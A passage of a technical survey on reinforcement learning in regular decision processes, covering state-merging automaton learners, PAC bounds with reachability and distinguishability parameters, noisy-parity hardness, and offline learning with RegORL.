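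κ measures how little the least informative labels reveal. If z is far below zero, almost every episode fails whatever the exact weights are, and the learner learns next to nothing from another failure. κ can be as large as about e^B, where B is the largest possible size of z. This parameter is what keeps the secret code out. With two actions and 20 steps, 40 weights are enough to write down a code that succeeds 99% of the time when every action is right and less than 1% of the time after a single mistake. But z must then rise by 10 with each correct action, so it is −195 for a sequence with no correct actions, and κ is more than 10^84. A small number of weights therefore doesn't guarantee efficient learning unless the labels are also informative. The sums that Efroni and colleagues study don't have this problem, because every score reflects partial progress.

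Computing the policy is also difficult, since the first algorithm of Chatterji and colleagues has to search through all history-dependent policies. But if z is a sum over steps, an agent that knows the weights only has to remember its current state, the step number and the total so far. This total replaces the machine state q, except that it can take any value, so the planner has to approximate it. If the agent can also reach every direction of the feature space to some minimum extent, this leads to a polynomial-time algorithm. It explores for more episodes, and its regret grows as K^(2/3), so the number of episodes it needs grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε².

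## Regular decision processes: finding a hidden automaton by exploration

An agent that learns a reward machine without a teacher has no finite guarantee, because the episodes that reveal the machine can be arbitrarily rare. In regular decision processes (RDPs), observations as well as rewards can depend on the distant past, but learning still has a finite guarantee because the bound includes parameters that limit this rarity.

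*Regular Decision Processes* (Brafman and De Giacomo, 2019) introduced the class with everyday examples. In one, a driver has a 0.1 chance of arriving with a damaged car and a 0.1 chance of not arriving at all if it has rained, then frozen, and stayed cold since. If it has only rained and not warmed up since, both chances are 0.01. The rain may have fallen any number of days ago, so no fixed number of recent days is enough to tell which case applies, but an automaton with a few states can keep track by reading the weather each day.

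### A hidden state that the history determines

An RDP contains a finite automaton with Q states. When the automaton is in state q and the agent takes action a, observation o and reward r follow with probability P(o, r | q, a). The automaton then moves to state τ(q, a, o, r), where τ is a fixed rule. The learner sees a, o and r but never q, and it doesn't know P or τ at the start. An MDP is the special case in which the automaton's state only has to record the last observation.

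All the randomness is in the observations and rewards, which the learner sees. An agent that knew τ could therefore work out q exactly, as the coffee robot does. In a general POMDP, the hidden state can change at random without any visible sign, so the agent can only keep a probability for each hidden state, and infinitely many such distributions may arise. Finding an optimal policy in a POMDP for endless runs is undecidable, which means no program can solve every case. But an RDP with a known automaton is an MDP with Q states, which value iteration can solve.

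Brafman and De Giacomo also proved that for every discounted POMDP and every ε > 0, there is an RDP whose optimal policy is within ε of optimal in the POMDP. Their construction gives each history its own automaton state, up to a length beyond which discounting makes later rewards negligible. The automaton is therefore far too large to use, and they left smaller approximations to future work.

### Comparing histories one at a time

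If two histories lead to the same automaton state, the same observations and rewards follow them with the same probabilities. A learner can therefore try to identify the states by grouping histories that seem to have similar consequences. Abadi and Brafman (2020), in *Learning and Solving Regular Decision Processes*, used this idea to build S3M, the first learning algorithm for RDPs. S3M records runs and counts which observations followed each history and action. It merges two histories if their counts are similar and both have at least a minimum number of samples, then assigns each rarer history to the group it resembles most. An existing program for learning automata looks for a small automaton that sends every history to its group, and the agent plans with that automaton.

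S3M worked on small tests. In one, two slot machines swapped their winning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 after every win. In another, an agent whose orientation turned 90 degrees after every three actions had to cross a 4 × 4 maze to a goal five steps away. The best version of S3M earned optimal or nearly optimal rewards overall, while R-Max, which wrongly treated the latest observation as the full state, did much worse. Each trial lasted only 10 to 15 steps, and much of what matters in these tests appears after short histories, which recur often.

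Longer histories don't recur, and *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) showed that S3M can need a number of episodes exponential in the size of the automaton. The paper's running example, a corridor guarded by enemies, shows why. The corridor is two cells wide, and each column has one enemy, in either the top or the bottom cell. At each step the agent moves to the next column and chooses a cell. The enemies prefer one cell in normal mode and the other in swapped mode, and the mode changes every time the agent runs into an enemy. The mode therefore depends on whether the number of hits so far is odd or even, which can't be determined from any fixed number of recent observations.

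With 40 columns, the automaton has 80 states, one for each column and mode. Suppose each enemy is in its preferred cell with probability 0.7. Even if the agent repeats the same 40 actions in every episode, any one history of 40 steps has a probability of at most 0.7^40, or about one in 1.6 million, so the learner needs more than 150 million episodes to collect 100 samples of it. Until then, no history that reaches the far end can start a group. But half of all random walks along the corridor reach the last column in normal mode. If the learner could pool all the histories that end there, about 200 episodes would give it 100 samples.

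### Random runs as the output of a probabilistic automaton

Ronca and De Giacomo's algorithm pools histories by building the automaton from the start state outwards:

1. The agent chooses uniformly random actions. After each step it stops with a small fixed probability p and restarts the environment.
2. It passes the recorded runs to AdaCT, an algorithm that learns automata from samples, and gets back an estimate of the states and of τ.
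3. For each learned state q and action a, it counts how often each observation and reward followed. The frequencies are its estimate of P(o, r | q, a).
4. The learned states now form an ordinary MDP, which it solves by value iteration.
5. To act, it follows τ from one state to the next as observations and rewards come in, and takes the best action for the current state.

The second step works because the environment and the random agent together form a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). This is an automaton that writes a sequence instead of reading one. In state q, it stops with probability p. Otherwise it emits the symbol "action a, observation o, reward r" with probability

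(1 − p) · (1/A) · P(o, r | q, a)

and moves to τ(q, a, o, r). It is probabilistic because chance picks the symbol, and deterministic because the symbol then fixes the next state. Computer scientists had already developed algorithms with PAC guarantees for learning such automata from samples.

The stop probability p makes every run end, as these algorithms require. If p is too large, runs rarely last long enough to visit every state. In a five-column corridor where the agent returns to the first column after the last, p = 1/50 gives runs of about ten laps on average.

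### Merging states whose futures look alike

*Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, 2022) describes how this family of algorithms works. The algorithm keeps a graph of safe nodes, which are states already identified, and candidates, which are the nodes one symbol beyond them. For each candidate, it collects the rest of every run that passed through it, as samples of the future from that point. If these samples differ clearly from those of every safe node, the candidate becomes safe and gets candidates of its own. If they match those of some safe node, the algorithm deletes the candidate and redirects its incoming arrow to that node.

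In the corridor with five columns, each enemy is in its preferred cell with probability 0.9. In normal mode, the preferred cell is the top one. From the start, the agent goes to the top or the bottom and is either hit or not, which gives four possible outcomes.

- "Top, not hit" leads to a candidate whose remainders start in the second column. No safe node has such a future, so the candidate becomes safe. It stands for the second column in normal mode.
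- "Bottom, not hit" has the same future, so the algorithm merges it into that node.
- After "top, hit", the next column is also the second, but hits are now common at the bottom and rare at the top. This candidate becomes safe as well, and stands for the second column in swapped mode.
- "Bottom, hit" matches it and disappears into it.

The same thing happens in every column. After one lap the arrows start to lead back to existing nodes, and the graph is complete with 10 safe nodes. Of its 40 arrows, 9 led to new nodes and 31 led to candidates that were merged with existing nodes. Each candidate is compared with at most 10 nodes, so 400 comparisons are enough. MERL would have to test a list of all automata with 10 states and four symbols, which has 10^40 entries.

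L* has to ask a teacher whether a particular ending earns a reward, but here random runs produce the endings that distinguish nodes, as long as these aren't too rare. In the corridor they are common. Under random actions, the next event is "top, hit" with probability 0.45 in normal mode and 0.05 in swapped mode. With 100 runs through each of two nodes, one in each mode, the sampling error in the difference is typically about 0.05, an eighth of the true gap of 0.4. By the square-root rule, a gap of 0.05 would take 64 times as many runs to detect equally well.

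An agent that always takes the bottom cell avoids 82% of the enemies in the long run. With the automaton, the agent knows the mode and so avoids 90%, which is the best possible.

### Four parameters and two bounds

Ronca and De Giacomo's guarantee depends on four properties of the RDP. They write n for the number of states, which is Q here.

| Parameter | Meaning | Corridor with 5 columns |
|---|---|---|
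| Q | Number of states in the smallest automaton that describes the RDP | 10 |
| Reachability ρ | Smallest probability with which uniformly random actions reach any given automaton state | 1/2 |
| Distinguishability μ | Smallest distance between the futures of two different states under random actions | 0.05 |
| η | Smallest non-zero probability of any observation and reward, given the state and action | 0.1 |

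In the corridor, random actions lead to a hit half the time in either mode. Both modes are therefore equally likely after each column, and one lap reaches each state with probability 1/2. The enemies are in their less preferred cell with probability 0.1, which is η. The value of μ is cautious, because any two states differ by at least 0.05 on every event that can happen next in either state, and by at least 0.4 on the event that best separates them. If the states are in different columns, anything that can happen next in one is impossible in the other, and the rarest such event has probability 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05. If they are the two modes of one column, the probability of every event differs by 0.4.

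With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of steps polynomial in Q, A, 1/ρ, 1/μ, 1/η, 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and log(1/δ). The computing time is also polynomial.

The powers depend on whether the learner knows an upper bound on Q in advance:

| | With a bound on Q | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with 1/ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε^10 |
| Growth with 1/(1 − γ) | 1/(1 − γ)^6 | 1/(1 − γ)^30 |
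| Effect of reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 | 100 times more steps | 10 billion times more |
| Effect of raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 | A million times more steps | 10^30 times more |

Both bounds are polynomial, but nobody could use the second one to plan an experiment. Without a bound on Q, a learner must always allow for another state that it hasn't yet reached or told apart from the others, so it has to keep lengthening its runs and tightening its tests. An engineer who is sure that 50 states are enough therefore gives the learner valuable information. Even with a bound on Q, the sixth power of 1/(1 − γ) is much worse than the third power in the best bounds for MDPs.

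The user also needs lower bounds on ρ and μ to know when training is complete. A state that random runs reach once in a million attempts will probably not appear in the first ten thousand, and the learner can't reliably distinguish two states whose futures differ by 0.001 until it has about a million samples of each.

### Why the parameters stay in the bound

Ronca and De Giacomo argue that this set of parameters is minimal, because for each parameter there are RDPs that are hard to learn due to that parameter alone. Distinguishability leads to a different kind of difficulty, in computing time, as in RDPs with a hidden parity bit.

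An example for Q, the number of automaton states, is a panel with 20 on/off switches and a lever. The lever gives a reward of 1 at one secret setting of the switches and nothing at any other. Flipping a switch shows its new position, so the agent always knows the setting. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings, and each is a separate automaton state. The other parameters don't make this problem hard. Nothing is random, so η = 1. Any two settings differ in some switch, and a random agent can tell them apart by flipping that switch next, which it does with probability 1/21. A random run of a million steps reaches any given setting with probability about 0.6. But the learner has to try the lever at one setting after another, which takes half a million tries on average.

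A quiz with a million pictures illustrates the effect of η. The environment shows a picture at random, the agent answers "left" or "right", and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the answers are assigned to pictures arbitrarily, the automaton needs only three states, which are "show a picture", "left is correct" and "right is correct". Random actions reach all three easily, and a single answer is enough to tell the last two apart. Learning τ is difficult because it has a separate entry for each picture, and each picture appears with probability η = 0.000001. To answer 95% of questions correctly, the agent has to know about 90% of the pictures and guess the rest, which takes 2.3 million rounds. Any one state and action can have at most 1/η possible observations, so η also limits the size of the table for τ.

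For ρ, Ronca and De Giacomo use a chain of states in which every action moves the agent forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the run. The agent makes a twentieth move forward in about one run in a million, whatever it does. If the best action in the last state is unknown, the learner needs about a million runs to find it. But the last state noticeably affects the value at the start only if its reward is enormous. With rewards capped at 1 and γ = 0.99, it adds at most 100 in one run in a million, or 0.0001 on average, which a learner with ε = 0.1 can ignore.

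In the chain, no policy reaches the last state more often than random actions do. The example therefore justifies a parameter that measures how easily the best policy can reach a state. But ρ measures how easily random actions reach it, and the two can be very different.

### A lock that only random exploration finds hard

The 20-step lock with a visible state shows the difference. A careful learner opens it after at most 20 failed episodes. The lock is an MDP, and so also an RDP with about 40 states. Its transitions are deterministic, so η = 1. The correct action leads to the next good state from a good state but never from a bad one, so the futures of the two states differ immediately, and μ = 1/2 under random actions.

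Only ρ is small, because random actions reach the last good state about once in half a million episodes. The algorithm explores only at random, so it has to wait that long, and a tighter proof alone would not fix this.

Every MDP is an RDP, but the 2021 guarantee for RDPs does not include R-Max's guarantee for MDPs as a special case. R-Max needs a number of steps polynomial in S and A for every MDP, including those in which some states are hard to find at random. The 2021 bound is polynomial only if random actions find every state reasonably often. The 2021 algorithm lacks R-Max's directed exploration, but it can handle a hidden automaton.

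Random actions are hard to replace, however. AdaCT treats two nodes as the same state when their futures look alike, but the future also depends on what the agent does next. If the agent went mostly to the top after one history and mostly to the bottom after another, the remainders would differ even if both histories led to the same state. If it never tried some action, two different states could look the same. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) gives an example in which the agent visits every automaton state but always waits. It can never learn from its data whether the environment's state depends on an earlier cue, because only the other action reveals that. Uniformly random actions avoid both problems because the agent acts the same way at every node and tries every action.

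### Exploring with a half-learned automaton

Ronca and colleagues combined the two kinds of exploration in 2022. Their algorithm uses the part of the automaton it has already learned to decide where to go, and acts at random only beyond it. Each episode has two phases:

- While the current history leads to a safe node, R-Max chooses the actions. It treats the safe nodes as the states of an MDP, and candidates as unknown territory worth visiting.
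- Once the history reaches a candidate, the agent takes uniformly random actions until the episode ends. The algorithm adds the rest of the episode to that candidate's sample.

When a candidate has enough samples, the algorithm promotes or merges it, and R-Max starts again with the larger automaton. The samples remain comparable because the agent always acts at random after reaching a candidate. Once a node is safe, the algorithm stops updating the statistics used to compare it, so the agent's later non-random behaviour there does not affect them.

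As in the proof for R-Max, the agent soon either has a nearly optimal policy or reaches an unknown state, which here is a candidate. The algorithm needs a limited number of visits to identify each candidate, and the automaton can only change a limited number of times. The total number of episodes is therefore finite, and polynomial if the automaton learner and R-Max both have polynomial guarantees. None of these numbers depends on how often random actions reach a distant state from the start.

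In the visible lock, the algorithm first learns the good and bad states at the second step, each reached by half of all episodes. R-Max then goes straight to the good state and random exploration starts from there, so the next step is just as easy to learn and the algorithm never has to make 19 correct guesses in a row. When the state is hidden, the same approach must fail because no method can find the secret code efficiently. The good and bad states early in that lock differ only in a reward that random actions reach once in several hundred thousand attempts, which makes μ tiny.

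The experiments show both effects. Ronca and colleagues compared their algorithm with the purely random exploration used in the 2021 method, and with R-Max, which treated the latest observation as the state. They trained each method five times on each task.

| Task | Difficulty | Result for the 2022 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machines whose probabilities shift after a win and reset after a loss | States far from the start are hard to reach at random | Succeeded where random exploration failed |
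| Enemy corridor | Mode changes with every hit | Worked with up to 64 columns |
| 8 × 8 grid, position invisible 20% of the time | Partial observability | Optimal after about 500,000 episodes |
| Abadi and Brafman's four tasks | Futures of different states are very similar | Poor overall, and no convergence on the harder versions of two tasks |

The grid is a POMDP, but a finite automaton was enough because the agent could learn to infer its position from its earlier moves. More generally, if only finitely many distributions over the hidden states can arise in a POMDP, the function that maps each history to its distribution serves as the automaton.

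Abadi and Brafman's tasks were hard because their distinguishability, μ, was small. In one of them, a secret sequence of k pulls makes every later pull win. Two states early in the sequence differ mainly in what happens after another k − 1 or so correct pulls, which a random player with two arms makes with probability of about 2^−(k − 1). Ronca and colleagues found that μ fell as k grew in all four tasks, and concluded that this caused the poor performance. In the corridor, the grid and the slot machines that reset, μ stays high however large the task becomes. S3M, which has no guarantee, did better on two of the three tasks for which Ronca and colleagues could compare published results. A method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, which also learns automata but relies on local search, failed to converge on any of the tasks in this study, and the 2022 algorithm failed to converge on any of the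 tasks that Toro Icarte and colleagues used. An algorithm with a PAC guarantee is therefore not the best choice for every problem, particularly when μ is small.

Ronca and colleagues also noted that their method is wasteful because R-Max discards everything it has learned each time the automaton changes, which could happen up to 40 times in the five-column corridor. For future work, they suggested automaton learners that cope better with low distinguishability and agents that act directly on histories where the automaton is still missing.

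Later guarantees for RDPs have mostly concerned learning from fixed data, where the agent can't choose how to explore. One of these, *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes*, replaces μ with a different measure of distance. Murjani and Patel's October 2026 review of related work includes no newer online algorithm with a PAC guarantee for RDPs. The 2022 bound is expressed in terms of the guarantees of its two components, so there is no explicit formula to compare with the MDP bound SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³).

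## A hidden parity bit: a small automaton that is hard to compute

The bounds for regular decision processes have to include distinguishability, μ, because there is an environment that can be identified from few episodes but, as far as anyone knows, only with an enormous amount of computing. In each episode the learner first sees m random bits, which its actions do not affect, and then guesses 0 or 1. The right answer is the parity of the bits in a secret subset of the m positions, which is the same in every episode. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. After the guess, the environment shows a label, which equals the parity with probability 0.9 and its opposite with probability 0.1. The learner earns 1 if its guess matches the label. An agent that knows the subset can earn 0.9 per episode on average, while blind guessing earns 0.5.

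The automaton for this has two parallel tracks, one for "parity 0 so far" and one for "parity 1 so far". It switches tracks when it reads a 1 at a position in the subset, and otherwise it stays on its track. It has two states per position plus a start state and an end state, so at most 2m + 2 states, or 102 for m = 50.

Of the parameters from the last section, only μ is bad here. Random actions reach each track half the time, and the rarest observation has probability 0.1. But the two tracks differ only in how the label combines with all the bits in between. Any particular run of m − 1 bits and actions has probability 4^−(m−1), so if the first position is in the subset, μ is 0.4 × 4^−(m−1). For m = 50, that is about 10^−30.

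A parity is easier to learn when observations along the way reveal something about it. In the enemy corridor, for example, the mode is a parity, and the next enemy is strong evidence of its value. If the parity environment showed the parity so far after every bit, also wrong 10% of the time, the learner could see which positions change it. About a hundred episodes and very little computation would then be enough for 50 bits.

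### Three bits by hand

Let m = 3 and let the subset be positions 1 and 3. Suppose first that the labels are always right, and that the learner sees 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the unknowns, where uᵢ is 1 if position i is in the subset. Counting modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, the episodes give

u₁ + u₂ = 1, u₂ + u₃ = 1, u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 0.

Adding the first equation to the third gives u₃ = 1. The second then gives u₂ = 0, and the first gives u₁ = 1. This is Gaussian elimination, which takes about m³ operations. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) notes that a number of clean examples proportional to m is enough.

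Now suppose that the third label is wrong. The same steps give u₃ = 0, u₂ = 1 and u₁ = 0, so the learner concludes that the subset is position 2 alone, and nothing in the three equations shows that anything went wrong. It needs more data and a different method. Suppose that each of the eight strings comes up once, with the same wrong label:

| Bits | 000 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 111 |
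|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True parity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Label shown | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The learner can count how many labels each of the eight possible subsets predicts correctly and choose the subset with the highest count. The true subset predicts seven correctly. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so every other subset agrees with the true parity on four strings, and the wrong label changes its count to three or five.

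Simpler statistics give no information about the parity. Among the strings that start with 1, two have parity 1 and two have parity 0, and the same holds for those that start with 0. The state-merging algorithms of the last section compare frequencies like these, so for large m they would merge the two tracks and treat the label as a coin toss. They would do the same with clean labels, a case Gaussian elimination solves easily, so their failure doesn't prove that the problem is hard.

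### Few samples, too many candidates

Counting matches works for any m. The true subset predicts each label with probability 0.9, and any other subset with probability 1/2. After n episodes, the chance that a given wrong subset gets at least 70% of the labels right is at most e^(−0.08n), and so is the chance that the true subset gets 70% or fewer. There are 2^m subsets, so the learner fails with probability at most 2^m · e^(−0.08n), which gives

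n = (m ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/0.08.

For m = 50 and δ = 0.05, that is 471 episodes. Every label is evidence for or against every candidate subset, unlike a failed guess at the secret code, so the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets.

But the learner has to check 2^50 subsets, or about 10^15, which takes 13 days at a billion per second. For m = 100, the learner needs only about 900 episodes, but checking the subsets at the same speed would take 40 trillion years.

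Another method is much faster at this noise level. For m = 50, the learner picks 50 episodes with independent equations, solves them as if the labels were clean, and tests the answer on the remaining episodes, repeating with a new selection if the answer fails. All 50 labels are right with probability 0.9^50, or about one in 200, so this case is easy in practice. The expected number of attempts still grows exponentially with m, doubling with every six or seven extra bits. For m = 500, the automaton has about 1,000 states and about 4,400 episodes are enough to identify the subset, but the method needs about 10^23 attempts. At a billion attempts per second, this would take over two million years.

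### The reduction, and a slip in the published proof

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) introduced the two-track automaton in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*. Their version generates strings of m random bits followed by the noisy label. They assumed that for some fixed noise rate below 1/2, no efficient algorithm can learn parities from such examples. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn to compute the probabilities of the strings that such automata produce. An algorithm that could would reveal the parity of any string x, because the parity is the label more likely to follow x.

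The theorem leaves open whether a learner could efficiently build a program that only produces similar strings. Such a program doesn't help in reinforcement learning, where a policy has to respond to whatever bits it is given.

Ronca and De Giacomo adapted the argument to show that no algorithm can learn every regular decision process in time polynomial in the other parameters alone. As printed, their Lemma 6 doesn't prove this. The lemma's environment shows a noisy label but rewards the agent for guessing the true parity. A reward of 1 after guessing 0 means the parity is 0, and a reward of 0 means it is 1. The learner can therefore ignore the noisy labels and apply Gaussian elimination to the true parities, which takes about 52 episodes for m = 50. The proof also requires only a policy within 1 of the best, and every policy meets that condition because the reward is at most 1.

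The repair is to let the reward follow the noisy label, as in the environment described above, and to ask for finer accuracy, such as ε = 0.1. The reward then adds nothing to what the label already shows. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some algorithm finds near-optimal policies for all regular decision processes in time polynomial in every parameter except μ.
2. Someone who has only a list of noisy parity examples can run it by playing the part of the environment. For each episode, they take one example, show its bits one by one, wait for the guess, show the label, and pay 1 if the two match. Actions don't affect the bits, so this is exactly the real environment. With the printed reward, they couldn't do this, because they would have to know the true parity.
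3. A policy that is right on a fraction p of strings earns 0.1 + 0.8p on average. If it is within 0.1 of the best, p is at least 0.875.
4. To test position i, they give the policy a random string and the same string with bit i flipped. The true parities differ exactly when i is in the subset. The policy gets both right at least 75% of the time, so a majority vote over repeated tests settles each position.

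The whole procedure takes polynomial time, which contradicts the assumption of Kearns and colleagues. Ronca and De Giacomo require a policy to be near-optimal after every history, including histories that end just before the guess, so discounting over the m steps doesn't weaken the result.

The repaired lemma shows that computing time must depend on μ to some extent, but not that the dependence must be as strong as in the paper's bound. That bound grows with 1/μ², which is about 10^60 for m = 50, while checking every subset takes only about 1/√μ steps. The parity environment also doesn't show that a bound on the number of samples must depend on μ.

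### How hard is noisy parity?

The best general algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003) use the fact that the sum of two examples is another example. If 110 has label 1 and 010 has label 0, then 100 should have label 1, which would mean that position 1 is in the subset. But summing makes the labels less reliable. With 10% noise, a sum of t labels is right with probability 1/2 + 0.8^t/2, which is 0.82 for two labels and 0.58 for eight. For 50 labels it exceeds 1/2 by less than 0.00001.

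The algorithm therefore has to isolate each position by adding as few examples as possible. It splits the positions into about ½ log₂ m blocks, sorts the examples by their bits in the last block, and adds pairs that match there, which turns that block into zeros. It then repeats this for the next block until it has sums of at most about √m examples that isolate one position, and takes a majority vote over many of these sums. Finding enough matches requires many examples, so both the time and the number of samples are 2^O(m/log m). Lyubashevsky showed in 2005 that m^(1+c) examples are enough, for any small constant c > 0, if the algorithm creates extra ones from random sums, but the time then rises to 2^O(m/log log m).

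According to Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, nobody had improved either running time by September 2026. They matched both running times for the related task of certifying that no subset fits a given set of random labels much better than chance. At 10% noise, sorting into blocks is faster than the lucky guess only when m is in the thousands, and neither method is feasible at that size.

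This long record is one reason to believe that noisy parity is hard. Another is a proof, also by Kearns and colleagues, that methods that learn only from averages over examples need exponential resources. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) lists assumptions of different strengths, from one under which the 2003 algorithm is essentially optimal to one that rules out only much faster methods. The result for regular decision processes assumes only that noisy parity has no polynomial-time algorithm. But nobody has proved even that, and some related assumptions were refuted in 2026.

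The exponential time hypothesis was one of them. It states that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical conditions, takes time exponential in the number of variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) cites two preprints that present refutations, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's Claude, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) treats the hypothesis as refuted. A refutation undermines two earlier hardness results for reinforcement learning with linear value functions, which assume a version of the hypothesis, according to *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025). The noisy parity assumption doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The 2003 algorithm already takes less than exponential time, and translating noisy parity directly into 3-SAT needs on the order of m² variables, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm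 gives no obvious gain.

AI systems also made progress on close relatives of noisy parity. *Exponential quantum speedup for F₃ⁿ-Subset-Sum* (2026), for which GPT 5.6 supplied three key ingredients, gives classical algorithms for noisy equations whose errors are 0 or 1 but whose modulus is larger than 2, such as 3. Such an error e satisfies e(e − 1) = 0, which turns each noisy equation into an exact quadratic one. Modulo 2, every number satisfies this condition, so the trick gives no information about noisy parity. Anthropic's November 2026 results concern learning with errors, another relative with a larger modulus. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the new attack needs a quantum computer and exploits algebraic structure in certain versions of the problem. Noisy parity with random bits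 has no such structure.

### Hard to predict or hard to explore

The only difficulty in the parity environment is predicting a label from m bits, which is supervised learning. Memory adds no difficulty, because a learner that saw all m bits at once would face the same computation. Exploration adds none either, because the learner's actions before the guess do nothing. Since neural networks often predict well in practice, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, asked whether reinforcement learning can remain hard when prediction is easy.

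Golowich and colleagues studied block MDPs, which are Markov environments where each observation reveals one of a few hidden states through an unknown decoding function. The number of episodes needed grows with log N, where N is the number of possible decoding functions, but the computing time of general methods grows with N itself, as in the parity problem. For any power C, they constructed a family of block MDPs in which learning to reach all the hidden states takes at least (HAS log N)^C times as long as prediction, where S is the number of hidden states.

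In their construction, prediction is no harder than solving a parity problem with little noise, and exploration is at least as hard as solving one with noise close to 1/2. The proof assumes that the time to solve noisy parity grows faster than any polynomial in 1/β as the noise rate 1/2 − β approaches 1/2. Observations within an episode depend on each other, unlike the examples in the standard problem, so the proof also has to establish that noisy parity stays hard when the noise is weakly dependent.

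This first result is about exploring without a reward. For agents that pursue a reward, they proved the weaker statement that an efficient algorithm can't rely only on a subroutine that solves the prediction problem. That subroutine is enough in some special cases, such as single-step episodes.

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) extends the hardness result to generalized block MDPs with only two hidden states, under an assumption about a continuous version of learning with errors. Again, a learner with unlimited computing time would need only a moderate number of episodes.

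## Regular decision processes learned from a fixed data set

The algorithms for regular decision processes described so far choose their own actions. A learner may instead have only a fixed data set, such as a year of records from warehouse robots that followed someone else's rules. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gave the first offline algorithm with a PAC guarantee for this setting. It assumes that all episodes last H steps and come from one behaviour policy. The learner doesn't need to know this policy, but it must depend on the history only through the automaton's state, so that histories leading to the same state have the same distribution over futures.

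In the T-maze, a simple example, an agent starts at one end of a corridor of N cells that leads to a junction. A cue in the first cell, 011 or 110, indicates whether the goal is above or below the junction, with equal probability. The cue never appears again. In the version that *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* uses, every later cell of the corridor shows 101 or 111 at random. The behaviour policy always goes east along the corridor, then turns north or south with equal probability. A correct turn earns 1. An agent can earn 1 in every episode if it remembers the cue, but earns 1/2 on average if it forgets.

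### Building the automaton one layer at a time

The algorithm, RegORL, splits the episodes into two halves, using one to learn the automaton and the other to learn a policy. It learns the automaton with ADACT-H, which adapts the state-merging algorithm AdaCT to episodes of fixed length. Like AdaCT, ADACT-H promotes or merges candidates, but it builds the automaton in layers, one for each time step. It forms the candidates for the next layer by extending each state in the current layer with every action-observation pair. The candidate with the largest sample becomes the first state of the new layer, and ADACT-H compares the others only with states already in that layer. When it merges a candidate with a state, it pools their samples.

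In the T-maze, the two cues should give two states in the layer after the start. One step east gives four candidates, because either state can be followed by the observation 101 or 111. Which of these appears is random and has no effect on the future, so the four candidates should merge into two. A correct automaton has one state at each end and two in every layer between, which makes 16 states for a corridor of six cells.

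Each state belongs to one time step, so the automaton has no loops, and a state that recurs, such as the mode in the enemy corridor, needs a separate copy for every step.

RegORL then replaces each observation in the other half of the data with the automaton state that the history has reached. The result is a data set from an ordinary MDP, so any offline method for MDPs can be used on it. Cipollone and colleagues use a method by Li and colleagues that runs value iteration but lowers the estimated value of state-action pairs with little data.

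### What the data have to cover

Like offline bounds for MDPs, RegORL's bound includes a measure of what the data cover. Cipollone and colleagues use the single-policy concentrability coefficient,

C = max over steps, states q and actions a of d\*(q, a)/d_b(q, a),

where d\*(q, a) is the probability that an optimal policy is in automaton state q at that step and takes action a, and d_b(q, a) is the same probability for the behaviour policy. The data only need to cover what one good policy does. They can leave out everything that only bad policies do.

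In the T-maze, C is 2 because both policies go east along the corridor, and the optimal policy always turns the correct way while the behaviour policy does so half the time. If the behaviour policy instead chose among the four directions at random at every step, an episode just long enough to reach the goal would contain the correct moves with probability 4^−(N+1). For ten cells, C would be more than four million.

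The coefficient C refers to the hidden states, so counting actions in the raw records isn't enough to check it. Suppose the behaviour policy knew the cue and always turned the wrong way. The records would contain many turns in both directions, but C would be infinite because no episode would contain a correct turn.

### Two distances between futures

ADACT-H also has to recognise that two states are different. For this it compares the probabilities of future prefixes. A prefix is the exact sequence of actions, observations and rewards over the next few steps. If p(e) and p′(e) are the probabilities of prefix e from two different states, two natural distances are

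L∞ = the largest value of |p(e) − p′(e)| for any single prefix e, and

L1 = the sum of |p(e) − p′(e)| over all prefixes of one length, for the length that makes this sum largest.

Each distance has its own distinguishability, the smallest distance between any two different states in the same layer.

In the bounds below, μ∞ and μ1 stand for these two numbers.

After either cue in a six-cell T-maze, the rest of the episode contains five random observations and one random turn, so each possible future has probability 0.5^6 = 1/64. Turning north earns 1 after one cue and 0 after the other, so no complete future can follow both cues. The L1 distance between the two states right after the cue is therefore 2, the largest possible value, while their L∞ distance is only 1/64. Each extra cell halves L∞ and leaves L1 unchanged. Random actions have the same effect as random observations. If the behaviour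 policy chose at random between walking and hopping east, L∞ would also halve at each such step.

ADACT-H uses L∞. It declares two samples of n₁ and n₂ futures different if the largest observed difference is at least

√(2 log(8(ARO)^(H−t)/δ) / min(n₁, n₂)),

where R is the number of possible reward values and H − t is the number of steps left. With 500 episodes for each cue, six cells and δ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.35, far above the true difference of 0.016. ADACT-H therefore merges the two states. Because it works forwards from the start, it can't correct this later, and the learned automaton has lost the cue for good. By the formula in the proof, about a million episodes per cue are enough to keep the states apart for six cells, and about 380 million for ten.

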